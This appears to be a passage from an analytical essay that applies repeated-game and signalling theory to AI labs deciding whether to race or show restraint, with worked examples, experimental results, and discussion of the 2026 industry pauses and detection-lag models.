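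The average under this rule is 2 − ε/(1 − 2ε), which is also the best that joint punishment could achieve if both signals were combined into one public signal with the same error rate. Private signals therefore need not be worse than public ones. Indifference requires a discount factor of at least 0.625 when ε is 0.1, and no discount factor is high enough once a quarter of the signals are wrong.

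The forgiveness rate has to be exactly right. If the gain from racing turned out to be 1.05 instead of 1, the rival would prefer to race all the time. A cautious firm could forgive a little less often, but then its rival would strictly prefer to restrain all the time, even after bad signals. The rival would then leave bad signals unpunished, and the original problem would return. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* finds a related problem with patience. If strategies have to work at every sufficiently high discount factor, and not just at one known value, players of a prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals never cooperate.

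Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, asks whether such rules could last in a population where some players experiment. In the example, a firm that always races earns 1.875 against a generous copier, the same as another generous copier would. Against a firm that always races, another firm that always races earns 1, while a generous copier earns 0.56. Always racing therefore does better in any mixture of the two and gradually takes over. Heller shows that Bhaskar and Obara's equilibria fail the same kind of test.

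This objection is serious if firms drift towards whichever strategy has earned the most. It matters less for a firm that has written a forgiving rule into its policy and sticks to it out of habit or conviction. Such a firm can forgive somewhat less often than the exact rate, and its rival will then do best by showing restraint.

### How much patience and precision any scheme needs

*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) gives the most general positive result. In almost any two-player game, sufficiently patient players can achieve every outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the other could hold it to, as long as the signals can take enough different values. The players don't need to communicate, and the signals don't need to be close to perfect. The theorem shows what is possible for extremely patient players, but it doesn't provide a plan that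 a company could follow.

How patient is patient enough? Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit that applies to public and private signals alike. In any equilibrium,

gain from a breach ≤ √[(δ/(1 − δ)) × detectability × variance of profit].

Detectability measures how much a breach changes the probabilities of the signals. Profit has to vary because firms that earn the same whatever happens are neither rewarded nor punished.

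Suppose two firms want to restrain together 90 per cent of the time and race together for the rest. The limit requires a discount factor of at least 0.58 when signals are wrong one time in ten, and at least 0.98 with the fast-release signal. The limit would still apply if an honest mediator collected every signal and told each firm what to do. Better sharing of information can solve the coordination problem, but it cannot make up for signals that carry little information.

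### Contrition and misreading

Contrite copying deals with a different kind of mistake, in which a firm races without provocation. The firm then accepts one round of punishment, restraining while its rival races, and afterwards both return to restraint. For instance, if a team rushes out a release against company policy, the company knows it was at fault and does not retaliate when its rival races.

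Contrition works when both firms know who was at fault. It fails when a firm has misread its rival, because that firm believes its own racing was justified. The rival sees the racing as unprovoked and races in response, which the first firm also sees as unprovoked. Neither believes it was at fault, so they take turns racing, just as firms that simply copy each other's last move do. To end the cycle, the firm that misread its rival would have to learn of its mistake, most easily from the rival itself.

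### How unverifiable talk can help

A firm accused of racing will deny it whether or not the accusation is true, so its denial is weak evidence. A firm's report of what it has seen its rival do is more useful. Compte (1998) and Kandori and Matsushima (1998) showed that firms can sustain cooperation by publicly reporting their private signals, even though nobody can check them. The reports give the firms a common record, so they again know when to punish.

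It is hard to get firms to report their signals honestly. If a bad report started a war that hurt both firms, the firm with the bad signal would keep quiet. If the accused firm had to compensate its accuser, the accuser would invent bad signals. The solution is to make each firm's earnings independent of its own reports. In the two-firm game, the accused could restrain in two periods out of three and the accuser in only one out of three. The accused would then average 1, but the accuser would still average 2, so it would have no reason to lie.

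With an error rate of 0.1, a punishment that lowers the accused firm's payoff by 1.25 is just enough to deter racing, and the firms' average payoff is 1.875. If they instead report every three periods and punish a firm only when all three signals about it were bad, the average rises to 1.96, but the punishment has to be a hundred times as large and the discount factor above 0.99. Grouping works with private signals because a firm doesn't know what its rival has seen until the rival reports, so the threat of punishment remains until then. It failed with public signals because the firms saw each result as it arrived.

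Awaya and Krishna (2016) found another way talk can help firms collude. Heller notes that under some plausible forms of private monitoring, their firms can collude more with unverifiable talk than without it. The firms report their own sales, which move closely together when all charge the same price and less closely when one secretly undercuts the others. A firm that cheats can no longer predict what its rivals will report, so it struggles to invent a figure that matches theirs.

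Firms in Compte's scheme and in Kandori and Matsushima's have nothing to gain or lose by lying in their reports, so their honesty is fragile too. A company that expected regulators or customers to read its report would have a reason to make its rival look bad. Heller nevertheless considers these arrangements sturdier than ones without communication, because the firms are indifferent only about what they report and strictly prefer to restrain.

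Cartels have usually wanted figures they could check. According to Mouraviev's *Private Observation, Tacit Collusion and Collusion with Communication* (2006), the makers of choline chloride, an animal feed additive, met every six months to compare their actual sales and verified the numbers through a trade association. Mouraviev models firms that can disclose their past output truthfully but risk a fine for meeting. If the fine is not too large, meeting is profitable for firms with intermediate discount factors. Very patient firms can collude without meeting, and impatient ones would cheat openly even if they met. AI companies that exchanged information about each other's pace would also have to consider competition law.

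### Three or more firms

Each additional firm adds signals that can be wrong. Two firms that watch each other receive two signals per period, while four firms that all watch each other receive twelve. If each signal is wrong one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one false alarm in a period rises from 2 per cent to 11 per cent.

Punishment also spreads, because when one firm races to punish another, a third firm sees only that the first is racing and may retaliate. In Bhaskar and Obara's version for many firms, a firm on the trigger strategy races as soon as it gets a bad signal about any rival, and it cares only whether any rival has begun to race, not how many have. Their scheme can still achieve almost full cooperation, but only if signals are nearly perfect. Strategies based on indifference generalize less well to other games. In *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Ely,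 Hörner and Olszewski (2004) found that in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, they cannot sustain the full range of cooperative outcomes, even as the noise disappears.

Adding a third firm reduces the losses involved in keeping reports honest. When firm B reports that firm A raced, A can pay C. B neither gains nor loses from the payment, and the money stays within the group. If mutual restraint still earned each firm 2, the three would average the full 2, whereas two firms with the same signals lose 0.125 each to false alarms. The arrangement fails if B and C secretly agree to accuse A and share the payment.

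### How people respond to private signals

Aoyagi and colleagues compared public and private signals in an experiment with 206 subjects at New York University. Each pair played a prisoner's dilemma that ended with probability 0.1 after every round, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9. One group saw their partner's choices exactly. In the other two groups, each signal was wrong one time in ten. Both players saw both signals in one of these groups, while in the other each player saw only the signal about their partner. Average payoffs were the same in all three groups. The table shows results from the last four games in each session, except for the two rows on responses to signals.

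| | Exact | Noisy, public | Noisy, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperated, all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated after cooperating and seeing a good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperated after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |

Players with private signals cooperated as often as players who saw everything. The difference in cooperation between private and public signals over all rounds was not statistically significant. This is surprising because theorists have struggled to sustain any cooperation in models with private signals.

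The players reacted more strongly to exact signals than to noisy ones, which is sensible but the opposite of what they would have done if they had sustained cooperation by making each other indifferent. With these payoffs, Ely and Välimäki's approach, which relies on that indifference, implies that a good signal should raise the probability of cooperation by 0.37 compared with a bad one when signals are noisy, and by 0.29 when they are exact. The actual differences were 0.30 with noisy private signals and 0.35 with exact ones.

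Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that about half the players with private signals used lenient strategies, which do not always punish a single bad signal, compared with a third of those who saw each other's exact choices. About a fifth kept a tally within set limits, adding a point for each good signal and subtracting one for each bad signal, and cooperated unless the tally was negative. A company could follow a rule like that without much difficulty. Another 27 per cent or so never cooperated, which in the two-firm game means always racing.

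Those permanent racers help to explain why players kept taking bad signals seriously. Only 61 per cent of players cooperated in the first round, so about 85 per cent of the bad signals after it were correct. No player had reason to be certain that a partner was showing restraint, and Sekiguchi's solution relies on that doubt.

The payoffs also favoured cooperation. With exact information, cooperation would have been sustainable at a discount factor as low as 0.26, compared with 0.5 in the two-firm game. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about firms that are only just patient enough to cooperate.

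Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied another kind of public noise, in which a player's intended choice was sometimes reversed and both players saw the result. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, a small amount of this noise increased overall cooperation, and players became slower to punish and quicker to forgive. But noise reduced cooperation in Aoyagi and Fréchette's earlier experiment, so the effect probably depends on the kind of signal.

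Larger groups have done much worse. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009), which Aoyagi and colleagues also describe, players met a different member of their group each round and could not see what happened in other pairs. Fixed pairs sustained cooperation, but groups of 6 and 14 did not, even though the threat of one defection spreading to everyone could in theory have sustained it.

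## Showing restraint by moving first or bearing a cost

A firm that cannot tell what its rival is doing can still try to reassure the rival about its own conduct. It can lead by showing restraint first, in the hope that the rival follows, or signal that it is careful by accepting a loss that a careless firm would refuse. A six-week delay might serve either purpose. It works as leadership only if the rival notices it and prefers to match it, and as a signal only if a careless firm would not have delayed.

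### Leading a rival that cannot see clearly

Suppose the leader has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier and the follower has the assurance payoffs. The table gives the leader's profit first.

| | Follower restrains | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| **Leader races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader races, because racing earns it 1 more whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and races too, so each earns 1. If the leader moves first and the follower sees its choice, the follower does best by copying it. The leader then shows restraint, because that earns it 2 and racing would earn it 1.

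According to *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell 1995), this advantage disappears if the follower's signal is even slightly noisy. Suppose the signal is wrong one time in a hundred, and both firms are sure that the leader will restrain. A follower that sees a sign of racing then treats it as an error and restrains anyway. The leader, knowing this, can race and earn 3, so the firms were wrong to expect restraint. If both are instead sure that the leader will race, the follower treats any sign of restraint as an error, and the leader gains nothing by restraining. The only equilibrium in which each firm makes a definite choice is therefore for both to race, as they would if they chose at the same time. The same holds if the signal is wrong one time in a million.

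A small cost of observing the leader has a similar effect. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that if the follower has to pay a little to observe the leader, both firms earn what they would if the follower couldn't see the leader's choice. A follower that is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check. AI companies face such a cost because reading a rival's system cards and risk reports takes staff time.

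### How doubt restores the lead

Bagwell's argument assumes that firms do not choose at random. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that if firms may randomize, there is always an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, as long as the noise is small.

In the example, let the signal be wrong with probability ε, and let the follower restrain after every good signal and after a fraction x of bad ones. Restraint costs the leader 1 and raises the probability that the follower restrains by (1 − 2ε)(1 − x), which is worth twice that much to the leader. The leader is therefore willing to choose at random if

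2(1 − 2ε)(1 − x) = 1.

When ε is 0.1, x is 0.375. The follower will randomize after a bad signal only if it then believes there is a 2/3 probability that the leader restrained, which requires the leader to restrain about 95 per cent of the time. The leader earns 1.875 on average, nearly the 2 it would earn with perfect observation. However, there is another equilibrium in which the leader restrains only 18 per cent of the time, and mutual racing is still an equilibrium too.

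The leader doesn't have to choose at random if the follower has another reason to doubt that it will restrain. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) examines leaders that know something about themselves that followers don't. Suppose one leader in ten is so short of money that it always races, and the follower can't tell which kind it faces. If ordinary leaders restrain, a bad signal lowers the follower's belief in restraint from 0.9 to 0.5. That is below the 2/3 needed for the follower to restrain, so it races. After a good signal it restrains. By restraining, an ordinary leader therefore raises the chance that the follower restrains from 0.1 to 0.9. This adds 1.6 to the leader's expected payoff, more than the 1 it gives up by restraining.

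A leader with a spotless reputation for restraint may find it harder to lead by example. If the follower were 99 per cent sure that the leader would show restraint, it would dismiss a bad signal as noise, and the leader would be tempted to race.

*Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) models followers that can pay for a more or less precise signal. The model has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of moving first. Costly observation therefore need not eliminate that value if the follower can choose how precise its signal is.

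Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested these predictions on 120 economics students in Berlin. Leaders could commit to a choice that paid only if the follower responded to it. The students kept the same role for five rounds but never met the same partner twice. The table shows how many leaders committed.

| Chance that the signal was wrong | Round 1 | Round 5 |
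|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Bagwell's result predicted behavior poorly once players had some experience, but the players did not follow van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium exactly either. When signals were wrong one time in ten, followers in that equilibrium would have ignored about 18 of the 48 signals that the leader had not committed, but they ignored only 7. Most followers took the signal at face value, which made leading worthwhile. The first round is less encouraging for AI companies, because 13 of the 20 leaders facing the noisiest signals did not commit, and companies won't get several practice rounds with new partners.

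Moving first also works only if the follower prefers to match the leader's restraint. If the follower had prisoner's dilemma payoffs too, and the firms met only once, it would race even if it saw the leader perfectly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI labs that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. In this model, one lab's restraint does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on how much they devote to research would lengthen it to 69 months.

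### A cost that a careless firm would not pay

A firm can also try to show what kind of firm it is. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal is meant to indicate. A signal that costs little is easy to fake, but an expensive one may leave a company unable to compete.

Suppose a careful firm has the payoffs of an assurance game and a careless firm has those of a prisoner's dilemma. A careful rival restrains if it trusts the firm and races if it doesn't. Being trusted raises a careful firm's profit from 1 to 2. A careless firm's profit rises from 1 to 3 because it races while its rival restrains, so it gains twice as much from being trusted as a careful firm does.

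Suppose a firm signals by delaying a release for s weeks. Each week costs a careful firm k and a careless one K. The delay separates the two types if the careful firm is willing to pay for it and the careless one is not:

ks ≤ 1 and Ks ≥ 2.

Both conditions can hold only if K is at least twice k. Burning money therefore cannot distinguish a careful firm from a careless one, since a dollar costs both the same. A delay might distinguish them if the careful firm loses less by waiting, perhaps because its customers value reliability. If each week of delay costs the careful firm 0.1 (k) and the careless firm 0.25 (K), a delay of eight to ten weeks would work. A six-week delay would be too short, because the careless firm would gain 2 by imitating it and lose only 1.5.

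If the rival misreads one time in ten whether the firm delayed, delay raises the probability of trust from 0.1 to 0.9, so it is worth 0.8 to the careful firm and 1.6 to the careless one. Only the careful firm would now accept a delay of between 6.4 and 8 weeks. A nine-week delay would have worked with perfect observation, but is now too long for the careful firm. Even within the right range, one careful firm in ten delays and is still not trusted. If the rival was already more than about 95 per cent sure that the firm was careful, it would trust the firm whatever the signal showed, so no firm would delay.

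Burning money can work as a signal if the careful firm expects trust to last. With a discount factor of 0.9, lasting trust is worth 10 to a careful firm. A careless firm with a discount factor of 0.4 would gain at most 3.3 from being trusted, even if nobody ever caught it racing, so only the careful firm would burn an amount between 3.3 and 10. But if the careless firm is as patient as the careful one and can race unnoticed for seven periods, burning money fails again, because trust is worth 10.4 to the careless firm.

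### When both firms have something to prove

Rivals often signal to each other at the same time. George Mailath's *Simultaneous Signaling in an Oligopoly Model* (1989) describes firms that compete on price over two periods and know only their own costs. Each wants its rivals to think its costs are high, because they will then expect it to charge more and will charge more themselves. Firms therefore generally set first-period prices above the level that would maximize immediate profit, although their rivals can still work out their true costs. Safety effort could rise in the same way if firms make more effort when they expect more from their rivals, and if they can appear careful only by actually making that effort.

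A firm that signals before it knows its rival's type may bear the cost for nothing, because a careless rival will race even if it trusts the firm. If the rival is careful with probability 0.5, being trusted is worth only 0.5 to a careful firm but 1 to a careless one. A careful firm that suspects its rival will therefore bear a smaller cost to be trusted, just when it most needs to reassure that rival.

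Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) argues that suspicious states can begin with a limited act of cooperation and risk more only if the other side reciprocates. Kydd applied this idea to Soviet concessions at the end of the Cold War. The size of the first step matters in a two-stage version of the two-firm game, where the firms see what happened in the first stage before starting the second. Suppose each firm thinks the other is careful with probability 0.5. In a single-stage game neither would show restraint, because a careful firm does so only if that probability is at least 2/3.

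Suppose 60 per cent of the total stakes are in the first stage. A careless firm that restrains there gives up 0.6 and gains 0.4 on average by exploiting its rival in the second stage, so it races at once and reveals its type. A careful firm loses 0.15 on average by restraining in the first stage and gains 0.2 in the second, so it restrains. If only 30 per cent of the stakes were in the first stage, the careless firm would restrain as well, and its rival would learn nothing. If 80 per cent were, the careful firm would not risk restraining. In this example, first-stage restraint distinguishes the two types only when that stage carries between half and two thirds of the stakes.

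By this reasoning, accepting outside evaluators, the first step in Amodei's September plan, would distinguish careful companies from careless ones only if it were burdensome enough to deter a careless company.

### Four ways to bear a cost

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest assume that AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lasting ability to get its way in every domain. A rival that fears this might start a war to prevent it. The table lists their four kinds of costly signal, with possible equivalents for an AI company.

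| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Possible equivalent for a company | Can it hold back an aggressive sender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise that customers and staff would punish it for breaking | Yes, if the cost exceeds the gain |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | A delayed release | No |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | A monitoring contract that it cannot cancel | No |
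| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers them by keeping its word | A deposit held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit exceeds the gain |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one by avoiding war. If war costs the sender c and the signal costs m, a restrained state will send the signal only if m is at most c. An aggressive state that sends it avoids war and then exploits its advantage, which is worth V. It gets V − m instead of −c, so only a signal that costs more than V + c would deter it. No cost meets both conditions. Instalment costs also fail, because the sender pays them whether or not it keeps its promise.

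Tying hands works differently. If an aggressive state would lose at least V by breaking its promise, it does better to keep it. Both kinds of state then make the promise and keep it, so the rival never learns which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to know. Deposits work the same way.

Deposits should be easier for companies than for states, because courts can enforce contracts between companies and the gain from breaking one is usually smaller than world dominance. In the two-firm game, a firm gains 1 by racing alone, so a deposit of slightly more than 1 would deter racing if the other firm always noticed it. With the first public signal considered earlier, the deposit has to be 2.5, the same as the joint punishment, and false alarms would sometimes make a restrained firm forfeit it.

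Deciding when to return a deposit is hard, because a firm could wait until it had the money back and then race. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could instead keep AI chips indefinitely in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the state broke its word. A company could similarly give a data-centre owner the right to cut off its access. A larger problem is that a deposit that looks enormous now might seem trivial to a company once powerful AI had made it far richer.

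Patell and Guest also point out that a sender's intentions can change. If a restrained state might become aggressive with probability p, its rival will start a war when p exceeds the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. A rival that would lose 10 in a war and 100 if dominated will tolerate a probability of at most 10 per cent. A distrustful company would race instead of going to war. Racing is less drastic, but it also makes trust less valuable.

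Companies' intentions can change quickly as investors and executives come and go. Anthropic's score in the Future of Life Institute's index barely moved after the company dropped its pledge to pause, so at least by that measure the pledge had not constrained it much.

### When a more precise signal hurts

More accurate signals do not always help the firm that reads them. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) analyses a decision-maker that approves or rejects an applicant after seeing a noisy measure of the applicant's effort. This effort is easier for better applicants but has no use except as a signal. A firm deciding whether to trust a rival is in a similar position if the rival can spend money purely to look careful.

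A more precise signal reduces mistakes due to luck, but it also makes effort more worthwhile, because an applicant that meets the standard can be more confident of approval, so some bad applicants start trying to meet it. More precision helps on balance when the signal is poor, but once the signal is very good, hardly any mistakes due to luck remain, and the decision-maker loses more from the extra bad applicants than it gains in accuracy.

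In one of Si and Zhou's examples, applicants' quality is spread evenly between 5 and 15, and approving an applicant is worth its quality minus 11. As the noise vanishes, every applicant above about 7.8 makes the effort and wins approval. Around 45 per cent of those approved are below 11, and so not worth approving. The decision-maker's average payoff is 0.28 per applicant, compared with 0.8 if it approved only those above 11.

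The decision-maker could avoid this by publicly committing to a high standard before applicants choose their effort. Only good applicants would then try, and more precise signals would always help. Without that commitment, the decision-maker is tempted to accept near misses after seeing the signals, and mediocre applicants count on that leniency.

The problem comes from a yes-or-no decision. Si and Zhou contrast this with a model in which the reward rises steadily with the sender's reputation. More precision also increases effort in that model, but it makes the signal more informative and does no harm. A firm that adjusts its safety effort gradually to its estimate of a rival's is therefore less exposed to the problem than one that either trusts the rival or races. The harm also depends on the effort being wasted. If careless firms had to do real safety work to look careful, a rival might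 welcome more imitators.

### Why warnings look manipulative

A firm that discovers a danger may want its rivals to slow down, but the rivals know that it would benefit from their slowing down even if there were no danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two labs that each have a private system for detecting risks. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

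Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious danger. If labs gave warnings only when the danger was real, a warning would be conclusive. But if half of all labs would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, to slow a competitor, the warning raises the rival's estimate only to 18 per cent. If the rival could run a test that exposed four out of five false warnings, a warning that passed would raise the estimate to 53 per cent. This fits the model's conclusion that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. If a lab discloses only its most alarming findings, its rival learns to distrust whatever it shares.

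The model also has a "hysteresis trap". Labs fear losing their place in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they act, and even compelling evidence does not lead them to act together.

A small disaster would be harder to dismiss as manipulation, but it might not slow the race either. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), such a "warning shot" has little effect in a winner-takes-all race unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance by leading governments to impose liability. It can even speed up the race if each competitor thinks its own system is safer than its rival's and wants to finish first.

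### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI lost training time when it halted some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, though its researchers could presumably do other work. Rivals had little way to verify the halt.

A careless company might well have paused too after such an attack, to limit its legal liability and avoid another embarrassment. If a careful company would have paused with probability 0.95 and a careless one with probability 0.7, a rival that had put the probability that OpenAI is careful at 0.7 should raise it only to 0.76 after seeing the pause.

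OpenAI said that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. That disadvantage would make the pause a better signal of its safety effort, but OpenAI had a reason to stress it, because the company wanted common standards that would bind its competitors. Even a large disadvantage would not be enough to show that OpenAI was careful, because a careless company might also have paused if it expected its rivals to slow down in response.

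Rivals could more easily check that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, since they could see that it was not for sale. OpenAI also gave up whatever the model would have earned. But a careless company might also shelve a model that was unreliable or too expensive to run. Rivals also could not tell how much OpenAI used it internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this difficulty in its model of AI competition, in which a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. A shelved model could stay hidden for much longer.

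Anthropic paused some of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. This was the hardest of these steps to check, because an outsider would need access to Anthropic's systems to know which environments it had stopped using and whether it had replaced them. How much Anthropic gave up depends on how much those environments had contributed to its models. Even a careless company would drop an environment that was teaching its models to misbehave, because customers don't want such models.

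Anthropic's six-week delay in November is a stronger candidate for a signal, because the company announced a minimum length in advance and rivals could see when large-scale training resumed. But it announced the delay alongside Amodei's proposals for legislation, and a careless company might accept a six-week delay to win rules that held its rivals back for longer. Anthropic would also lose little if its competitors matched the delay, because it would keep its position relative to them. It would lose most if nobody followed, so a company that delayed despite expecting that outcome would have given its rivals better evidence that it was careful.

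## Slow detection and doubts about the rival

A firm that slows down loses ground until its rivals find out and follow. The time they take to find out is the detection lag, and two papers by Fudenberg and Koh examine how long it can be before restraint breaks down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a firm can restrain itself only by stopping for good, and that the danger ends once both firms have stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms slow down and speed up again, and the danger depends on how far they have moved ahead of progress in safety.

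### Why perfect observation limits the race

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop. A firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does. Development also creates a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster may occur at a given moment if none has occurred yet. The hazard depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard is zero and they keep earning from the technology they have built. If only one stops, the hazard continues because its rival is still developing.

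When one firm has stopped development, its rival weighs the profit from continuing against the hazard. If another month would raise all its future profits by 3 per cent, the rival continues if the chance of losing them is 2 per cent but stops if it is 4 per cent. Stopping becomes more attractive as the technology advances, until the firms reach a level at which either would stop if the other did. Under perfect observation, neither firm ever passes this level.

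To see why, suppose both firms have reached the ceiling. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this immediately and stop too, so stopping ends the danger. If the firm continued, it would lose even in the best case, where its rival stood still. The same reasoning holds for more than two firms. Each firm that stops leaves fewer racing, and the last one has no reason to continue.

The ceiling may be dangerously high, because each firm counts only its own lost profits. A firm whose own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year would keep advancing until the hazard reached 0.5 a year, or a 39 per cent chance of disaster within a year.

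In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a prize. Suppose a firm's progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.3, gaining share from an equally advanced rival adds another 0.5, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The firms reach the ceiling when the hazard is 0.8, after about 3.5 units of time. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh compute, both firms stop there, and the chance of a disaster before they stop is 78 per cent. If the firms split the prize evenly whatever they did, they would stop after 1.0 units, and the chance would be 22 per cent.

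Fudenberg and Koh's result also depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when development does. In an appendix, they let the hazard stay at its highest level after both firms stop, as it might if finished models could still cause a disaster. In that case, stopping only prevents further increases. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 0.1, the result no longer sets any ceiling.

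### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random lag. News arrives at a rate ω, so the mean lag is 1/ω. The news is never false, but until it arrives, the firm can't be sure whether its rival is racing or has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh work out a simple case in which a firm's own development raises its profit at rate α and its rival's development lowers it at rate β. The hazard is a constant λ, and firms discount future profits at rate r. Because λ is greater than α, each firm would stop at once if it knew the other had stopped. If the firms could observe each other perfectly, both would therefore stop at the start.

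If both race for ever, each firm's profit grows at α − β, while discounting and the hazard reduce its value at r + λ. Racing is then worth

1/(r + λ − α + β)

for each unit of current profit. If one firm stops and its rival races until it hears, the stopped firm's profit shrinks at a rate β and the hazard remains. News reaches the rival at a rate ω, and from then on each unit of profit is worth 1/r, because the danger is over. Stopping first is therefore worth

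(1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω).

This is more than the value of racing if ω(λ − α + β) is greater than rα, or

ω > rα/(λ − α + β).

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the threshold is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, so stopping first is worthwhile if the mean lag is below 15 units of time.

That lag is very long, given that a disaster would occur after one unit of time on average. At the threshold, the chance that the rival learns of the stop before a disaster is only 1 in 16. Stopping is still worth the risk because a unit of profit is worth 10 if both firms have stopped and only 1.18 if both race forever.

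Firms need faster news if development is more profitable or if they are less patient. They can manage with slower news if the hazard is higher, because racing exposes a firm to the danger for ever, while a firm that stops is exposed only until its rival hears. A higher β also allows slower news, because a rival's progress hurts a racing firm for as long as the race lasts but hurts a stopped firm only during the lag.

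If news is slower than the threshold, endless racing is an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by stopping alone. Both firms stopping at the start is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to stop now does best by stopping too. If news is faster than the threshold, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, unless a disaster comes first.

Suppose news of a stop arrives at a rate of 0.1, well above the 1/15 needed to make stopping first worthwhile. If one firm stops while its rival races on, there is still a 91 per cent chance of a disaster before the rival hears. For the rival to hear in time in nine cases out of ten, the mean lag would have to be about 0.11 units, less than a hundredth of the longest lag at which stopping first is worthwhile. A firm may therefore have good reason to stop even when the news will probably reach its rival too late to prevent a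 disaster.

### Waiting for the other to stop

Even when stopping first is better than racing forever, each firm would rather stop second, because the firm that stops first loses ground to its rival during the lag. The table gives the value of each position for the same numbers, per unit of profit at the moment of the first stop.

| News rate | Mean lag | Stops first | Stops on hearing the news | Advantage of stopping second |
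|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9.88 | 9.95 | 0.07 |

The firms are in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first. Every moment of joint racing carries the full hazard, and with these numbers each firm loses 7.5 per unit of time while both delay. At a news rate of 10, the whole advantage of stopping second is less than what a firm loses in a tenth of a unit of time, so the firms have little reason to hold out for long.

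Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result. If the hazard stays within limits, a rival's progress always hurts the other firm, and news arrives fast enough, the firms pass the ceiling by an average distance at most roughly proportional to the mean lag. The guarantee is conservative, and in this example it applies only if the mean lag is below about 0.05 units.

### A rival that may never stop

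So far each firm has known that its rival would stop on hearing the news. Suppose instead that with probability p the rival is willing to stop, and otherwise it will race whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call a firm that never stops a "crazy type", but a company that believed there was no danger would behave the same way. The results depend on the odds that the rival is willing, p/(1 − p).

Two firms that are both willing to end the race can do so in two ways. One can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. Or both can stop at an agreed time, each trusting the other without proof.

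A firm that stops first gains if its rival is willing to stop too and loses if it is not. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile only if the odds that the rival is willing are at least the loss divided by the gain. If the rival learns of the stop sooner, it responds sooner, which increases the gain and lowers the required odds.

A firm that has agreed to stop racing at the same time as its rival can cheat by continuing until it learns that the rival has stopped. Waiting keeps the firm from falling behind if the rival never stops, but it prolongs the danger if the rival has stopped and the news has yet to arrive. Faster news shortens that delay, so waiting for proof adds less danger and joint stopping becomes harder to sustain.

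Together, these conditions divide the possible odds into three regions:

- **Low trust.** Neither way of stopping works, and in every equilibrium both firms race for ever.
- **Medium trust.** Willing firms can stop together, but neither would stop first. Stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria.
- **High trust.** Stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise race until it heard, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Two willing firms may still both hold out for ever by chance, but the probability is at most the square of the odds needed for stopping first divided by the actual odds.

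If news is fast enough, the odds needed for stopping together exceed those needed for stopping first, and the medium region disappears.

### When faster news makes things worse

The paper traces what happens at odds of 0.09, when each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing. The table shows a willing firm's expected payoff from four plans, with r, λ, α and β unchanged. The payoffs for stopping together and for waiting for proof assume that a willing rival stops now. The payoffs for stopping first and for racing for ever assume that a willing rival races until it hears of a stop.

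| News rate | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race for ever | Trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | Medium |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Low |
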